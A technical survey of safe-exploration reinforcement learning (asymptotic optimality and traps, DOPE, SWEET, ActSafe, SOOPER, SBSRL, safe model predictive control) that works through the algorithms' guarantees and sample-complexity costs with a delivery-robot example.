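*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that some agents explore until they are destroyed or can no longer do much. The theorem concerns an agent that lives a single life without resets and cannot rule out in advance any environment that a computer could simulate, including environments whose rules change over time.

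The agent must be *strongly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every such environment, with probability 1, its value approaches the best value still achievable from its current situation. The standard sounds mild because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could there. The last premise, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's real environment never lets it come arbitrarily close to receiving the maximum reward forever.

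Under these premises, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable and recurring opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced real-world agent that cannot destroy itself has lost a lot of ability.

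The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent has tried a procedure ten times with poor results. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An agent that never made that attempt would be suboptimal in that environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent must make it. The same argument applies to the twelfth attempt and every later one. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

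One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful. A second theorem reaches a slightly weaker conclusion for agents that only need to be optimal on average over time.

Cohen and colleagues accept that an agent can reasonably give up this form of optimality. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a probability for every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step is worth at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability it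 assigns to the change never coming rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss the higher reward if the change comes at step 200, but it also avoids the risks of further exploration.

Another option is to leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's behaviour. Mentee's reward is guaranteed to eventually match or exceed the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. It was tested in a 10 × 10 grid where, on average, a fifth of the cells held traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until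 they fell into traps. Mentee can still generalise badly and enter a trap while acting on its own, so its guarantee covers reward but not survival.

### DOPE: one bonus for reward and another for cost

The theorem matters less if the agent can rule out strange environments. A robot that models its environment with a finite set of states and fixed transition probabilities has no reason to expect an eleventh fall into a canal to go better than the first ten. It can also quantify its uncertainty and use it differently for reward and for cost.

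*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm of this kind for CMDPs with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. The agent knows a safe starting policy and its expected cost d_b, which is below the budget d. The difference d − d_b is the *slack*. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step.

For every state and action at each step of the episode, the agent keeps a count n and the average reward r̂, the average cost ĉ and the observed frequency P̂ of each next state. It then calculates two widths:

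w = √(2 ln(6SAHK/δ) / n)

u = sum over next states of [ √(4 P̂(1 − P̂) L / n) + 14L/(3n) ], with L = ln(2SAHK/δ).

The width w covers errors in the average reward and cost, and u covers errors in the transition probabilities. The formula for u comes from a *Bernstein inequality*, which depends on how much the results have varied. If every result has been the same, the first term is zero and the rest shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the delivery robot's penalty of 10,000, a Bernstein width would fall below 1 after about 86,000 clean trips, compared with 184 million for a Hoeffding width.

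The agent adds both widths to the cost and a larger multiple of them to the reward. (Bura and colleagues minimise a cost where this version maximises a reward, which reverses the sign of the bonus.)

cautious cost = ĉ + w + Hu

optimistic reward = r̂ + H/(d − d_b) × (3w + Hu)

An unfamiliar action therefore looks both more rewarding and more dangerous than the data suggest. The multiplier H/(d − d_b) enlarges the bonus to make up for the reward the agent gives up by being cautious. Without a large enough bonus, the safe starting policy could look better than a mixture that includes unfamiliar actions. With H = 10 steps, a budget of d = 5 and a starting policy with cost d_b = 1, the multiplier is 2.5.

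The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the safe starting policy for the first K_0 episodes.
2. Compute the averages and widths from all the data so far. The widths define a set of plausible models.
3. Choose a policy and a plausible model together, so that the policy's optimistic reward in that model is as high as possible while its cautious cost stays within d. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.
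4. Run the policy for one episode, update the counts and go back to step 2.

The first step is necessary because the widths start out so large that even the safe starting policy can fail the cautious test. Running this policy reduces the uncertainty about the states it visits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, K_0 is S²AH⁴/(d − d_b)².

The agent is optimistic about both the reward and the model, which is why the algorithm's full name includes "doubly optimistic". The agent checks the cost in a model that it picked for its high reward, so the true expected cost may be higher. But for any plausible model, the difference is at most the total of Hu along the policy's path, and the cautious cost already includes that amount. So with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy that the agent runs meets the budget in the real environment.

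A cautious agent can still try a new action by mixing a small probability of it into a safe policy. Suppose the delivery robot makes a single decision each day, with a catastrophe costing 1, a budget of 0.001, δ = 0.05 and a billion planned trips. There are no later states, so we can leave out u, and w is √(52.4/n). The long route passes the cautious test only after about 52 million trips. For the untried short route, the formula uses n = 1, which gives a cautious cost of 7.2. Once the uncertainty about the long route is negligible, the robot may take the short route with a probability of about 1 in 7,200 each day. Even if the short route is certain to destroy the robot, this adds an expected cost of only 1/7,200 a day, which is within the budget of 0.001.

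The guarantee therefore allows the agent, on rare occasions, to risk actions it knows nothing about. Bura and colleagues warn that their approach gives no guarantee for any individual run, and that the system could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states, which might be completely unacceptable. The algorithm also assumes that transition probabilities are the same in every episode, so if a familiar bridge ices over, the bonus and penalty stay the same unless the state includes temperature.

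### What the bound and the experiments show

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret of DOPE over K episodes is at most

S H³ √(AK) / (d − d_b).

The average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Halving the slack doubles this bound and makes the initial phase four times as long.

An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), also combines a reward bonus with a cautious cost and with high probability never violates the constraint. But it plans with its single best estimate of the model, and its bound is larger by a factor of √S (10 for a task with 100 states).

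Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on three small simulated tasks, averaging 20 runs of each. In the first, a base station sends video to a device over a fast or a slow connection. The aim is to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast connection for at most 5 of 10 steps on average. The second task is a shop that holds up to six items, and the third is a ring of three states. The safe starting policies used at most a fifth of the budget.

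DOPE did not violate the constraints in any task. Its regret grew steadily while it ran the starting policy, then levelled off as the theory predicts. OptPess-LP was also safe, but it was so cautious that it kept choosing the starting policy for long periods and built up much more regret. OptCMDP, which is optimistic without being cautious, learned fastest but violated the constraints substantially. These results support the idea that a cautious agent needs a strong incentive to explore. They are weak evidence about catastrophes, because the costs were routine ones, such as using a fast connection, and the budgets were large.

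### Safe exploration before the reward is known

Designers sometimes want an agent to learn its environment before receiving a task. In *reward-free* reinforcement learning, the agent explores without any reward, then uses its data to find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a safety constraint to the exploration phase. The strong claim in its title depends on which quantities are treated as constants.

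The SWEET framework also begins with a safe starting policy. It calculates a bound U(π) on the model's error about policy π, which holds for any reward or cost whose total per episode is at most 1. A policy is allowed if its estimated cost plus U(π) is within the budget. The agent runs only the starting policy until that policy meets this condition with some margin. It then runs the allowed policy with the largest U(π), choosing policies only to reduce uncertainty, and stops when no allowed policy has a U(π) above a chosen threshold. In the version for finitely many states, the bonus for each state and action is proportional to 1/n, and U is four times the square root of the expected total bonus, with a cap on that total, so the error bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

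The later task may call for a policy that was not allowed during exploration. Huang and colleagues handle this with mixtures, in which the agent follows an uncertain policy in a fraction of episodes and the safe starting policy in the rest. They construct U so that a mixture's U is at least that fraction of the uncertain policy's U. If U is small for every allowed mixture, it cannot be very large for the forbidden policy. For example, if the starting policy passes with 0.1 to spare and every allowed policy has a U of at most 0.01, then no policy, allowed or not, has a U above 0.2.

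The argument is elegant, but it means that the agent learns about dangerous behaviour by occasionally doing it. A robot would learn about the loading dock by driving to its edge on a small share of days, and the proof assumes that it can still work the next day. Learning this way is acceptable if a violation means exceeding a power budget in a mobile phone network, one of the applications that Huang and colleagues suggest, but not if the first violation destroys the robot.

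Without a safety constraint, the number of episodes needed for an error of ε is about HS²A/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, which matches the best previous result. With a constraint on exploration only, it is about

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²).

Here Δ is the budget minus the lowest cost any policy can achieve, and κ is a known lower bound on the starting policy's slack. If Δ and κ are fixed, the number still grows with S, A, H and 1/ε as it does without the constraint, so in this sense safety adds almost nothing to it. If the later task has its own constraint, with a margin of Δ_min, the 1/ε² becomes 1/(ε²Δ_min²).

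### What happens as the budget shrinks

Neither Δ nor κ can be larger than the budget d, because costs are never negative. A strict budget therefore makes both small. The table shows the most favourable case, in which the starting policy has zero cost and both margins are almost equal to d. It uses ε = 0.1 and ignores constants.

| Budget d | SWEET's bound, compared with no constraint | DOPE's initial phase, compared with a slack of 1 |
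|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 200 times | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 1 million times | 10,000 times |
| 0.001 | 10 billion times | 1 million times |

"Nearly no additional sample complexity" fairly describes the first row. The budget in the last row is not strict, since it would allow the delivery robot one catastrophe in 1,000 trips.

Scaling the costs makes this worse. Huang and colleagues assume that an episode's total cost is at most 1. Suppose a designer considers a catastrophe 10,000 times as bad as scraping a kerb, and allows an average of one scrape's worth of harm per trip. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1, the cost of a scrape and the budget are both 0.0001. The factor 1/Δ² alone is then at least 100 million.

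These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might in principle avoid the blow-up. A related result suggests that some of it is unavoidable. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent with a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state, so that nothing it does in training causes harm. They write ζ for the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Ignoring logarithms, the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best reward is proportional to

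SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) if the policy may exceed the budget by ε

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget at all.

The first expression is the same as for a problem without constraints. The second is both an upper and a lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the hardest environments, and halving the slack quadruples the data needed.

The option that needs fewer samples can far exceed a small budget. With a budget of 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the policy's expected cost may be as high as 0.101, which is 101 times the budget. Reducing ε to 0.001 limits the expected cost to twice the budget but takes 10,000 times as many samples.

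Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, showed that an agent can do about as well by learning from its own episodes instead of a simulator. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are allowed and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. Their algorithm also uses one bonus for reward and another for cost, but it subtracts the cost bonus, which lowers the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. When no violations are allowed, it compensates by tightening the budget. The guarantee of no violations applies only to the final policy. Liu and colleagues also limit the total violation during learning, but their measure lets an episode below the budget offset one above it, which makes sense for fuel but not for collisions.

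A designer may not know the slack either. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) acknowledges that the slack is hard to estimate in practice, though any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, with looser bounds giving weaker results. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate the slack to within a factor of 2 with a simulator, but this requires a number of extra samples proportional to 1/ζ².

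At a budget of exactly zero, there is no slack, so none of these guarantees for strict constraints applies. DOPE's reward bonus would require division by zero, and SWEET's bound is infinite. Different formulas would not solve the problem, because an agent that only counts results can never show that a risk is exactly zero. By the rule of three, even a million trips without a catastrophe are consistent with a risk of 3 in a million. An agent that treats each state separately would therefore have to keep to its safe starting policy forever. To go beyond that policy, it needs an assumption that lets it infer the safety of a new situation from familiar ones, such as a known limit on how sharply the environment can change between them.

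## Planning in continuous environments under the worst plausible model

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it cannot keep a separate count for each state. It has to infer what will happen at 1.1 metres per second from what happened at 1.0, using a learned model with error bars. For any policy π, the agent can then ask for the highest expected cost that any plausible model predicts:

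P(π) = max over plausible models g of J_c(π, g).

The safe set contains every policy with P(π) ≤ d. If the true function is among the plausible models, a policy's real expected cost cannot exceed P(π), so the agent can approve a policy it has never run. However, the safe set is small at first, and the set of plausible models is infinite, so the agent cannot check each one to find the worst.

### Why the safe set must grow on purpose

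Suppose the delivery robot approaches a gate beside an unfenced loading dock. It always starts to brake 2 metres before the edge, and it can vary only its speed. A speed of 1 metre per second earns a reward of 1. Higher speeds use more battery and earn slightly less, except that from 1.8 metres per second the robot arrives before the gate closes and earns 3. The robot knows all this, but not how far it travels while braking at each speed. It knows only that the stopping distance rises by at most 4 metres for each extra metre per second, and that its measurements are accurate to 0.1 metres. (We leave out noise for now.)

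At 1 metre per second, the robot stops within 0.5 metres, or 0.6 at worst. Any speed up to 1.35 metres per second is therefore safe, because 0.6 + 4 × 0.35 = 2. But an agent that only maximises reward would not try these speeds, because they are known to earn less than 1. Optimism about reward does not help, because no policy in the safe set could earn more. So the robot drives at 1 metre per second forever and never gets the reward of 3.

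A robot that wants to widen its safe set instead tries the fastest speed it can approve:

| Speed tried (m/s) | Measured stopping distance (m) | Fastest speed now in the safe set (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 1.74 | 1.51 | 1.83 |

After four trials, the robot can move at 1.8 metres per second, and it has never gone over the edge. The increases in speed get smaller as it nears the limit. With this measurement accuracy, it can never approve a speed above about 1.95, although the true limit in this example is 2.

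The agent can never reach some safe policies. Suppose a robot moving at 8 metres per second would leap across the dock and land safely, but would fall at any speed between 2 and 8. An agent that widens its safe set gradually would not discover the leap. Vignola and colleagues therefore compare their agent only with policies connected to a safe starting policy by a continuous path of safe policies.

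### ActSafe: widen first, then earn

ActSafe, the algorithm by As and colleagues, separates learning into two stages. In the first, it ignores the task and chooses the policy and the plausible model that maximise

E[ |σ(s_0, a_0)| + |σ(s_1, a_1)| + … + |σ(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})| ],

where |σ| is the size of the model's error bar for the next state. The policy must belong to the safe set. The agent therefore uses the plausible models twice, once optimistically to find out where it might learn most and once pessimistically to check the cost. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward under the same safety rule.

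In the theoretical version, the safe set grows outward from the safe starting policies. A new policy π joins if the set already contains a policy π′ for which

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D is an upper bound on how much π's cost can exceed that of π′. It depends on how much their actions differ and on known limits on how sharply the cost and the environment can change. D plays the same role as the 4-metre limit in the example.

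As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs meets the budget. They also prove that the final policy's reward is within ε of the best that the agent could reach in H widenings of the safe set. The first stage is long enough once its number of episodes n satisfies

n / (Γβ⁴) ≥ constant × (H + 1) × T⁶ / ε².

Here T is the length of an episode, β is the factor that multiplies the error bars, and Γ is the largest reduction in uncertainty that n episodes could produce. The 1/ε² arises because the error in a policy's predicted cost is at most proportional to the total of |σ| along its path, and that total shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

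The theoretical version is hard to run in continuous environments. In the Gaussian process experiments, the researchers drew several random trajectories from the model for each candidate plan and took the highest cost among them as the worst case. They subtracted a large penalty from a plan's score if this cost exceeded the budget. A small sample can miss the true worst case, so these experiments test an approximation that the theorem does not cover.

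The approximation worked on two small control tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without violating the safety constraint. A version that planned with only the model's mean prediction was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an algorithm that explores without a safety constraint. Because the mean-prediction version differs from ActSafe only in lacking pessimism, its failure is good evidence that pessimism prevented the violations. But ActSafe finished with a lower reward than both alternatives. The danger, such as a pendulum swinging too fast, was also frequent enough that a careless agent meets it within ten episodes.

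For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. This version adds λ|σ| to the cost at each step instead of searching for the worst model. The theory requires λ to be large enough to cover the model's error, but the researchers tuned it as a hyperparameter.

These agents also had a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 4% of the total training) during which violations did not count. According to As and colleagues, a neural network with random initial weights cannot keep an agent safe without prior knowledge, and a real team could collect the first data under supervision. The warm-up is reasonable for studying frequent, minor violations, but if the first violation destroys the robot, the warm-up has to happen in a simulator or with a human driving.

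After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations on Safety Gym tasks than earlier algorithms. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, which scored much worse on safety. In another test, the agent practised for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment before moving to a second with different motor gearing and floor damping. Without both pessimism and a cautious optimisation method, it did not always make the move safely. Pessimism sometimes reduced its reward.

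The cautious optimiser matters because a correct safety rule helps little if the search for a policy breaks it. ActSafe uses a *logarithmic barrier*, which subtracts a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget, so the predicted cost stays below the budget throughout the search. A Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after a violation, and the version of ActSafe that used one kept violating the constraint even after the warm-up.

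The exploration stage also helped the agent learn from less experience when rewards were rare. On three Safety Gym tasks that gave hardly any reward until the robot was close to its target, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the budget only once. On a cart task with similarly rare rewards, ActSafe learned well from 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX failed with 1 million and needed 1.25 million.

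According to As and colleagues, the safety constraint left ActSafe a smaller space to explore. In this task, however, the agent earned reward only when the cart was near the centre, where the constraint also kept it. A constraint that excluded the rewarding region would have had the opposite effect.

### SOOPER: hand over while the budget can still cover the rescue

An agent running ActSafe may earn very little reward during the algorithm's first stage. Wendl and colleagues criticise this approach for making the agent learn an extra policy unrelated to its task, and for allowing arbitrarily poor performance until exploration ends. Their algorithm, SOOPER, earns reward and widens the safe set at the same time.

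SOOPER relies on a safe starting policy. Before each action, the agent checks whether

cost so far + γ^t × Q(s_t, a_t) < d.

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost that follows if the agent takes this action and then lets the starting policy finish the episode. The agent takes the action if the inequality holds; otherwise, the starting policy takes over.

Suppose the budget is 1, costs are not discounted, and the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.4 by scraping kerbs. If it turns left, the starting policy could finish the trip at a further cost of at most 0.3. The total would be at most 0.7, so the robot may turn left. If it drives on into an alley, the starting policy might incur another 0.7 getting it out. That would bring the total to 1.1, so the starting policy takes control before the robot enters the alley.

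The rule keeps the expected cost within budget because the agent takes an action only if the starting policy can still finish within budget afterwards. The agent can also visit places that the starting policy would never enter, as long as that policy could get it out within budget.

To avoid searching for the worst model, SOOPER calculates Q with the mean prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

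cost + λ|σ|, with λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) × β / σ_w.

Here m is the number of components in the state, σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise and C is a constant at least as large as the highest cost of a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a little uncertainty adds a lot to the predicted cost.

The agent trains on rollouts of its learned model. A simulated episode ends when the starting policy would take over in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to the lowest future reward the starting policy would earn from there under any plausible model. If that reward is 5, the agent benefits from avoiding the handover only when it can safely earn more than 5 by itself. This builds the constraint into the simulated environment, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

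The full objective is to maximise

E[ sum over t of γ^t r̃_t + (γ^t λ_explore + γ^(t/2) λ_expand) × |σ(s_t, a_t)| ],

where r̃ is the reward with the final payment just described. The λ_explore term encourages the agent to look for higher reward, and the λ_expand term encourages it to widen the safe set. Widening keeps more of its weight late in an episode. At step 200, with γ = 0.99, the factor γ^t is 0.13 and γ^(t/2) is 0.37.

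Wendl and colleagues prove that the total regret over N episodes is at most proportional to

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ again measures how much there is to learn. For smooth environments Γ grows slowly, so the average regret per episode falls towards zero. This improves on ActSafe's guarantee, which concerns only the policy after exploration. As the model improves, Q falls and the starting policy has to intervene less often.

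The proof needs a starting policy whose expected future cost, from every state, is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. DOPE only needs its starting policy to meet the budget from the beginning of an episode, a much easier requirement to meet. For example, a policy that always takes the long route may have an excellent record but be useless from halfway down an alley, because it has never had to leave one.

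In simulation, the researchers trained starting policies in environments with slightly wrong dynamics, then let the agents continue learning with the correct dynamics. SOOPER was the only method that met the budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed safe. It also met the budget when it learned from camera images, and when its starting policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

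The researchers also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout. This is better evidence than simulation alone because the delays and randomness were real, but it concerns average cost on one task. In the simulated tests, the researchers usually estimated a policy's cost from 128 episodes. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each episode would have about an 88% chance of not appearing in any of them.

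### SBSRL: satisfy every sampled model

ActSafe and SOOPER both replace the worst plausible model with something easier to compute. SBSRL, by Vignola and colleagues, instead draws M random functions from a Gaussian process before learning starts and requires the policy to meet the budget in each one. In every episode, it solves

maximise J_r(π, μ)

subject to J_c(π, g_i) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model g_1, …, g_M

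and J_σ(π, μ) ≥ d_σ.

Here μ is the model's mean prediction, and J_σ is the total of |σ| that the policy expects to meet in an episode.

Suppose the budget is 1, Δ is 0.2, and three sampled models predict costs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for a policy. The agent rejects the policy because 0.9 exceeds the limit of 1 − Δ = 0.8. An agent trained on the average cost over several simulators would have accepted it, because the average is only 0.5.

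The safety margin Δ is necessary because, even with enough samples, the closest one may differ from the true function by up to a distance ζ. The margin covers the largest difference in cost that this distance can cause:

Δ = ζ × √m × T² × C_max / σ_w,

where C_max is the highest possible cost of one step. As data arrive, the agent also clips each sampled function to the current error bars. If the error bars contain the true function, clipping can only bring a sample closer to it. The samples therefore become more alike, and the agent can approve policies that it had to reject earlier.

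The last line of the problem replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement that the agent encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, d_σ, in each episode. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does this, the requirement changes nothing. Otherwise, the agent has to choose a more informative policy. The designer still has to set d_σ, but does not have to decide how much reward a unit of uncertainty is worth.

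Eventually, no policy satisfies all the constraints. The assumptions guarantee that some policy always satisfies the cost constraints, so none of the policies that do can also satisfy the information constraint. Every policy the agent considers safe therefore leads only to states whose outcomes it can predict well. The agent would learn little from exploring further within the safe set, so it stops exploring, drops the information constraint and takes the policy with the highest predicted reward.

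The threshold determines how good that policy is. Vignola and colleagues set

d_σ = ε × σ_w / (2 × G × T × β),

where G is the larger of the highest reward and the highest cost of one step. The error in a policy's predicted reward is at most about GTβ/σ_w times its total uncertainty. If that total is below d_σ, the prediction is within ε/2 of the truth. When the agent picks the policy that looks best, it may overrate this one by ε/2 and underrate a better one by ε/2, so it loses at most ε. The number of episodes before it stops grows in proportion to Γ³/ε².

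With Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode on the pendulum and cart tasks, with nearly optimal rewards. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean prediction violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum task, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which explored for three and five episodes, respectively, before pursuing reward. The information constraint made little difference in SBSRL's first episode because pursuing reward alone already produced plenty of new data.

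Vignola and colleagues also tested an ensemble version on a remote-controlled race car, using recorded drives to prepare the model. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. In three runs, SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within the constraint, while a version that relied on the average cost prediction had higher costs during training. As with ActSafe, the guarantee applies to the Gaussian process version, but the car used neural networks.

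### Keeping a way back when nobody resets the robot

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all learn in episodes, and the environment resets after each one. But a working delivery robot usually has to continue from wherever it is. Control engineers handle this by making sure the robot can always return to safety.

Koller and colleagues use model predictive control with two plans at each step. The *performance plan* is designed to accomplish the task, using an approximate estimate of uncertainty. The *safety plan* must satisfy all constraints even under the worst plausible prediction errors and end in a safe region, where a backup controller can keep the system out of danger from then on. For a car on a motorway, the constraint might be to stay in the lane, the safe region a strip along the lane's centre, and the backup controller a simple program that holds the car there.

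Both plans begin with the same action. The agent takes that action, then plans again from its new state. If it cannot find a new safety plan, it follows the rest of the old one, which still leads to the safe region. An agent that starts with a safety plan therefore always has one, provided the model's error bars are right.

In experiments on a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the safety plan was important for avoiding crashes and the performance plan for solving the task. As and colleagues object that methods of this kind cannot guarantee a nearly optimal policy and need a lot of computation in real time.

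*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee about exploration. The agent looks for a plan that stays within the constraints and returns to the safe region under every plausible model. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also pass through a state where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

The agent may never reach the uncertain state, because it plans with a model that could be wrong. Prajapat and colleagues show that it collects useful data anyway. If the agent follows the planned path closely, it reaches the uncertain state and takes a measurement there. If it strays far from the path, its predictions must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and it has collected data at that point. Exploration stops when no plan is both safe and informative.

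The full algorithm, SageDynX, limits exploration to what the task requires. It stops exploring when the reward it can already guarantee is close to the highest reward that any plausible model allows. It also replans as soon as it has taken a useful measurement, so the robot rarely has to drive back to the safe region, though it must be able to.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation, where a drone followed a heart-shaped path and a car followed a race track. Over ten runs of each task, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either an agent that did not learn or one that explored for a fixed time before pursuing the task. Computing each plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control.

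The safety guarantee is stricter than a limit on expected cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the permitted states, however long it runs. The guarantee requires the designer to know which states are permitted, supply a safe region in which the system can move between any two points, and set a hard limit on the size of every disturbance.

Prediction errors can also grow quickly along a plan. If neighbouring paths can separate by a factor of L at each step, an error of e per step can become

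e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

after h steps. With L = 1.1 and 50 steps, an error of 1 millimetre per step becomes 1.16 metres. A cautious planner must then keep more than a metre away from every obstacle or make much shorter plans.

### How the guarantees change as catastrophes become rarer

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL limit only the expected cost of each episode, so small risks can still add up over many episodes. If a catastrophe costs 1 and ends the episode, keeping the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over 1,000 episodes requires a budget of about 0.00001 per episode. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list safety constraints on individual states as future work.

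A small risk budget also requires an accurate model. If the predicted risk of catastrophe could be wrong by 0.1, the agent cannot distinguish a policy with a 1 in 1,000 risk from a harmless one, so a pessimistic agent rejects both.

ActSafe's theorem has the same problem. Its safety guarantee holds for any ε, but it guarantees that the agent will reach a policy only if the agent can approve that policy with a margin of ε below the budget. With a budget of d = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the margin is larger than the budget, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will get beyond its starting policies. The agent may remain safe and learn nothing useful.

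Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by somewhat more than 10,000, because β and Γ also grow with the amount of data. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 multiplies the bound by at least 100 million. Doubling the length of episodes multiplies it by 64.

These figures describe how a sufficient number of episodes grows, but ActSafe needed far fewer in practice. With 100-step episodes, the factor T⁶ alone is a trillion, while ActSafe explored the pendulum task in ten episodes. An engineer who relies on those ten episodes can't use the theorem as evidence of safety, and ten episodes are too few to provide direct evidence about a rare event.

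SBSRL's safety margin leads to a similar difficulty. For a robot with four state components, episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the margin Δ is 2 million times ζ, with ζ in metres. The margin must be smaller than the budget d, so for d = 0.001 one of the sampled models has to match the true function to within half a nanometre. A formula for a cost that can occur only once per episode would drop one factor of T and allow an error of 50 nanometres. No realistic number of samples and no realistic sensor can achieve either level of accuracy.

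SOOPER would hardly explore under such a budget. A catastrophe adds nothing to the cost so far until it happens, so the decision to hand control to the starting policy depends entirely on the pessimistic estimate Q. While the uncertainty penalty in Q exceeds 0.001, the starting policy controls the robot all the time. The robot is then exactly as safe as that policy, and the guarantee depends on the evidence the policy's designers already had about its safety.

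Reducing δ, the probability that the error bars fail to contain the true function, has a much smaller downside. In the earlier example of a Gaussian process with one measurement, cutting δ a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 0.00001, raises β from 6.0 to 7.4, which makes the error bars about a quarter wider. This favours the guarantees of Koller and Prajapat, in which δ limits the chance of ever leaving the permitted states. But δ does not include the chance that the designer's assumptions about the environment are wrong.

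### Avoiding a place without ever visiting it

Despite these figures, an agent can avoid a hidden place it has never visited. The robot at the loading dock never fell. It needed to know where the edge was and how far it travelled while braking, not how often robots fall, and it could learn about braking at lower speeds.

At 1.8 metres per second, the last measurement in the table puts the stopping distance at no more than 1.85 metres, which is 15 centimetres short of the edge. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the edge is still more than seven standard deviations away, so the probability of a fall is below one in a trillion. Measurements accurate to 10 centimetres are thus enough to rule out a risk far smaller than 1 in 1,000. The general bounds require nanometre accuracy because they have to hold for any cost function, including one in which the danger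 begins exactly where the robot stops.

A cliff edge violates the smoothness assumption, but if the designer marks everything beyond the edge as forbidden, the model only has to be accurate on the ground in front of it.

The argument works only if the robot can recognise the danger beforehand. As and colleagues assume that the cost function is known, and Prajapat and colleagues assume that the constraints are. In SOOPER's experiments, the agent also learned the cost function from data. A neural network trained without any examples of a fall may predict zero cost beyond the edge. Pessimism about motion does not correct this, because the predicted cost could still be zero even when the robot is predicted with certainty to go over the edge.

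The railway crossing is harder, because uneventful crossings narrow the error bars without revealing the risk of a jammed wheel. ActSafe would soon stop directing exploration to the crossing, SBSRL would count it as fully explored and SOOPER would not hand over control. In SageDynX, the designer could include a jam among the possible disturbances. If a jam can throw the robot 2 metres sideways, the planner must keep it 2 metres away from every danger, because a jam could happen at any step. The robot would then be safe but would probably never use the crossing, and it would gain nothing from learning.

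The robot's error bars are based on data from dry days, so every plausible model predicts that it can stop on the icy bridge. A plan for returning to safety relies on the same predictions about the brakes, so it fails too. SOOPER's starting policy may not help either, because once the robot is in the middle of an icy slope, there may be no action that prevents a slide.

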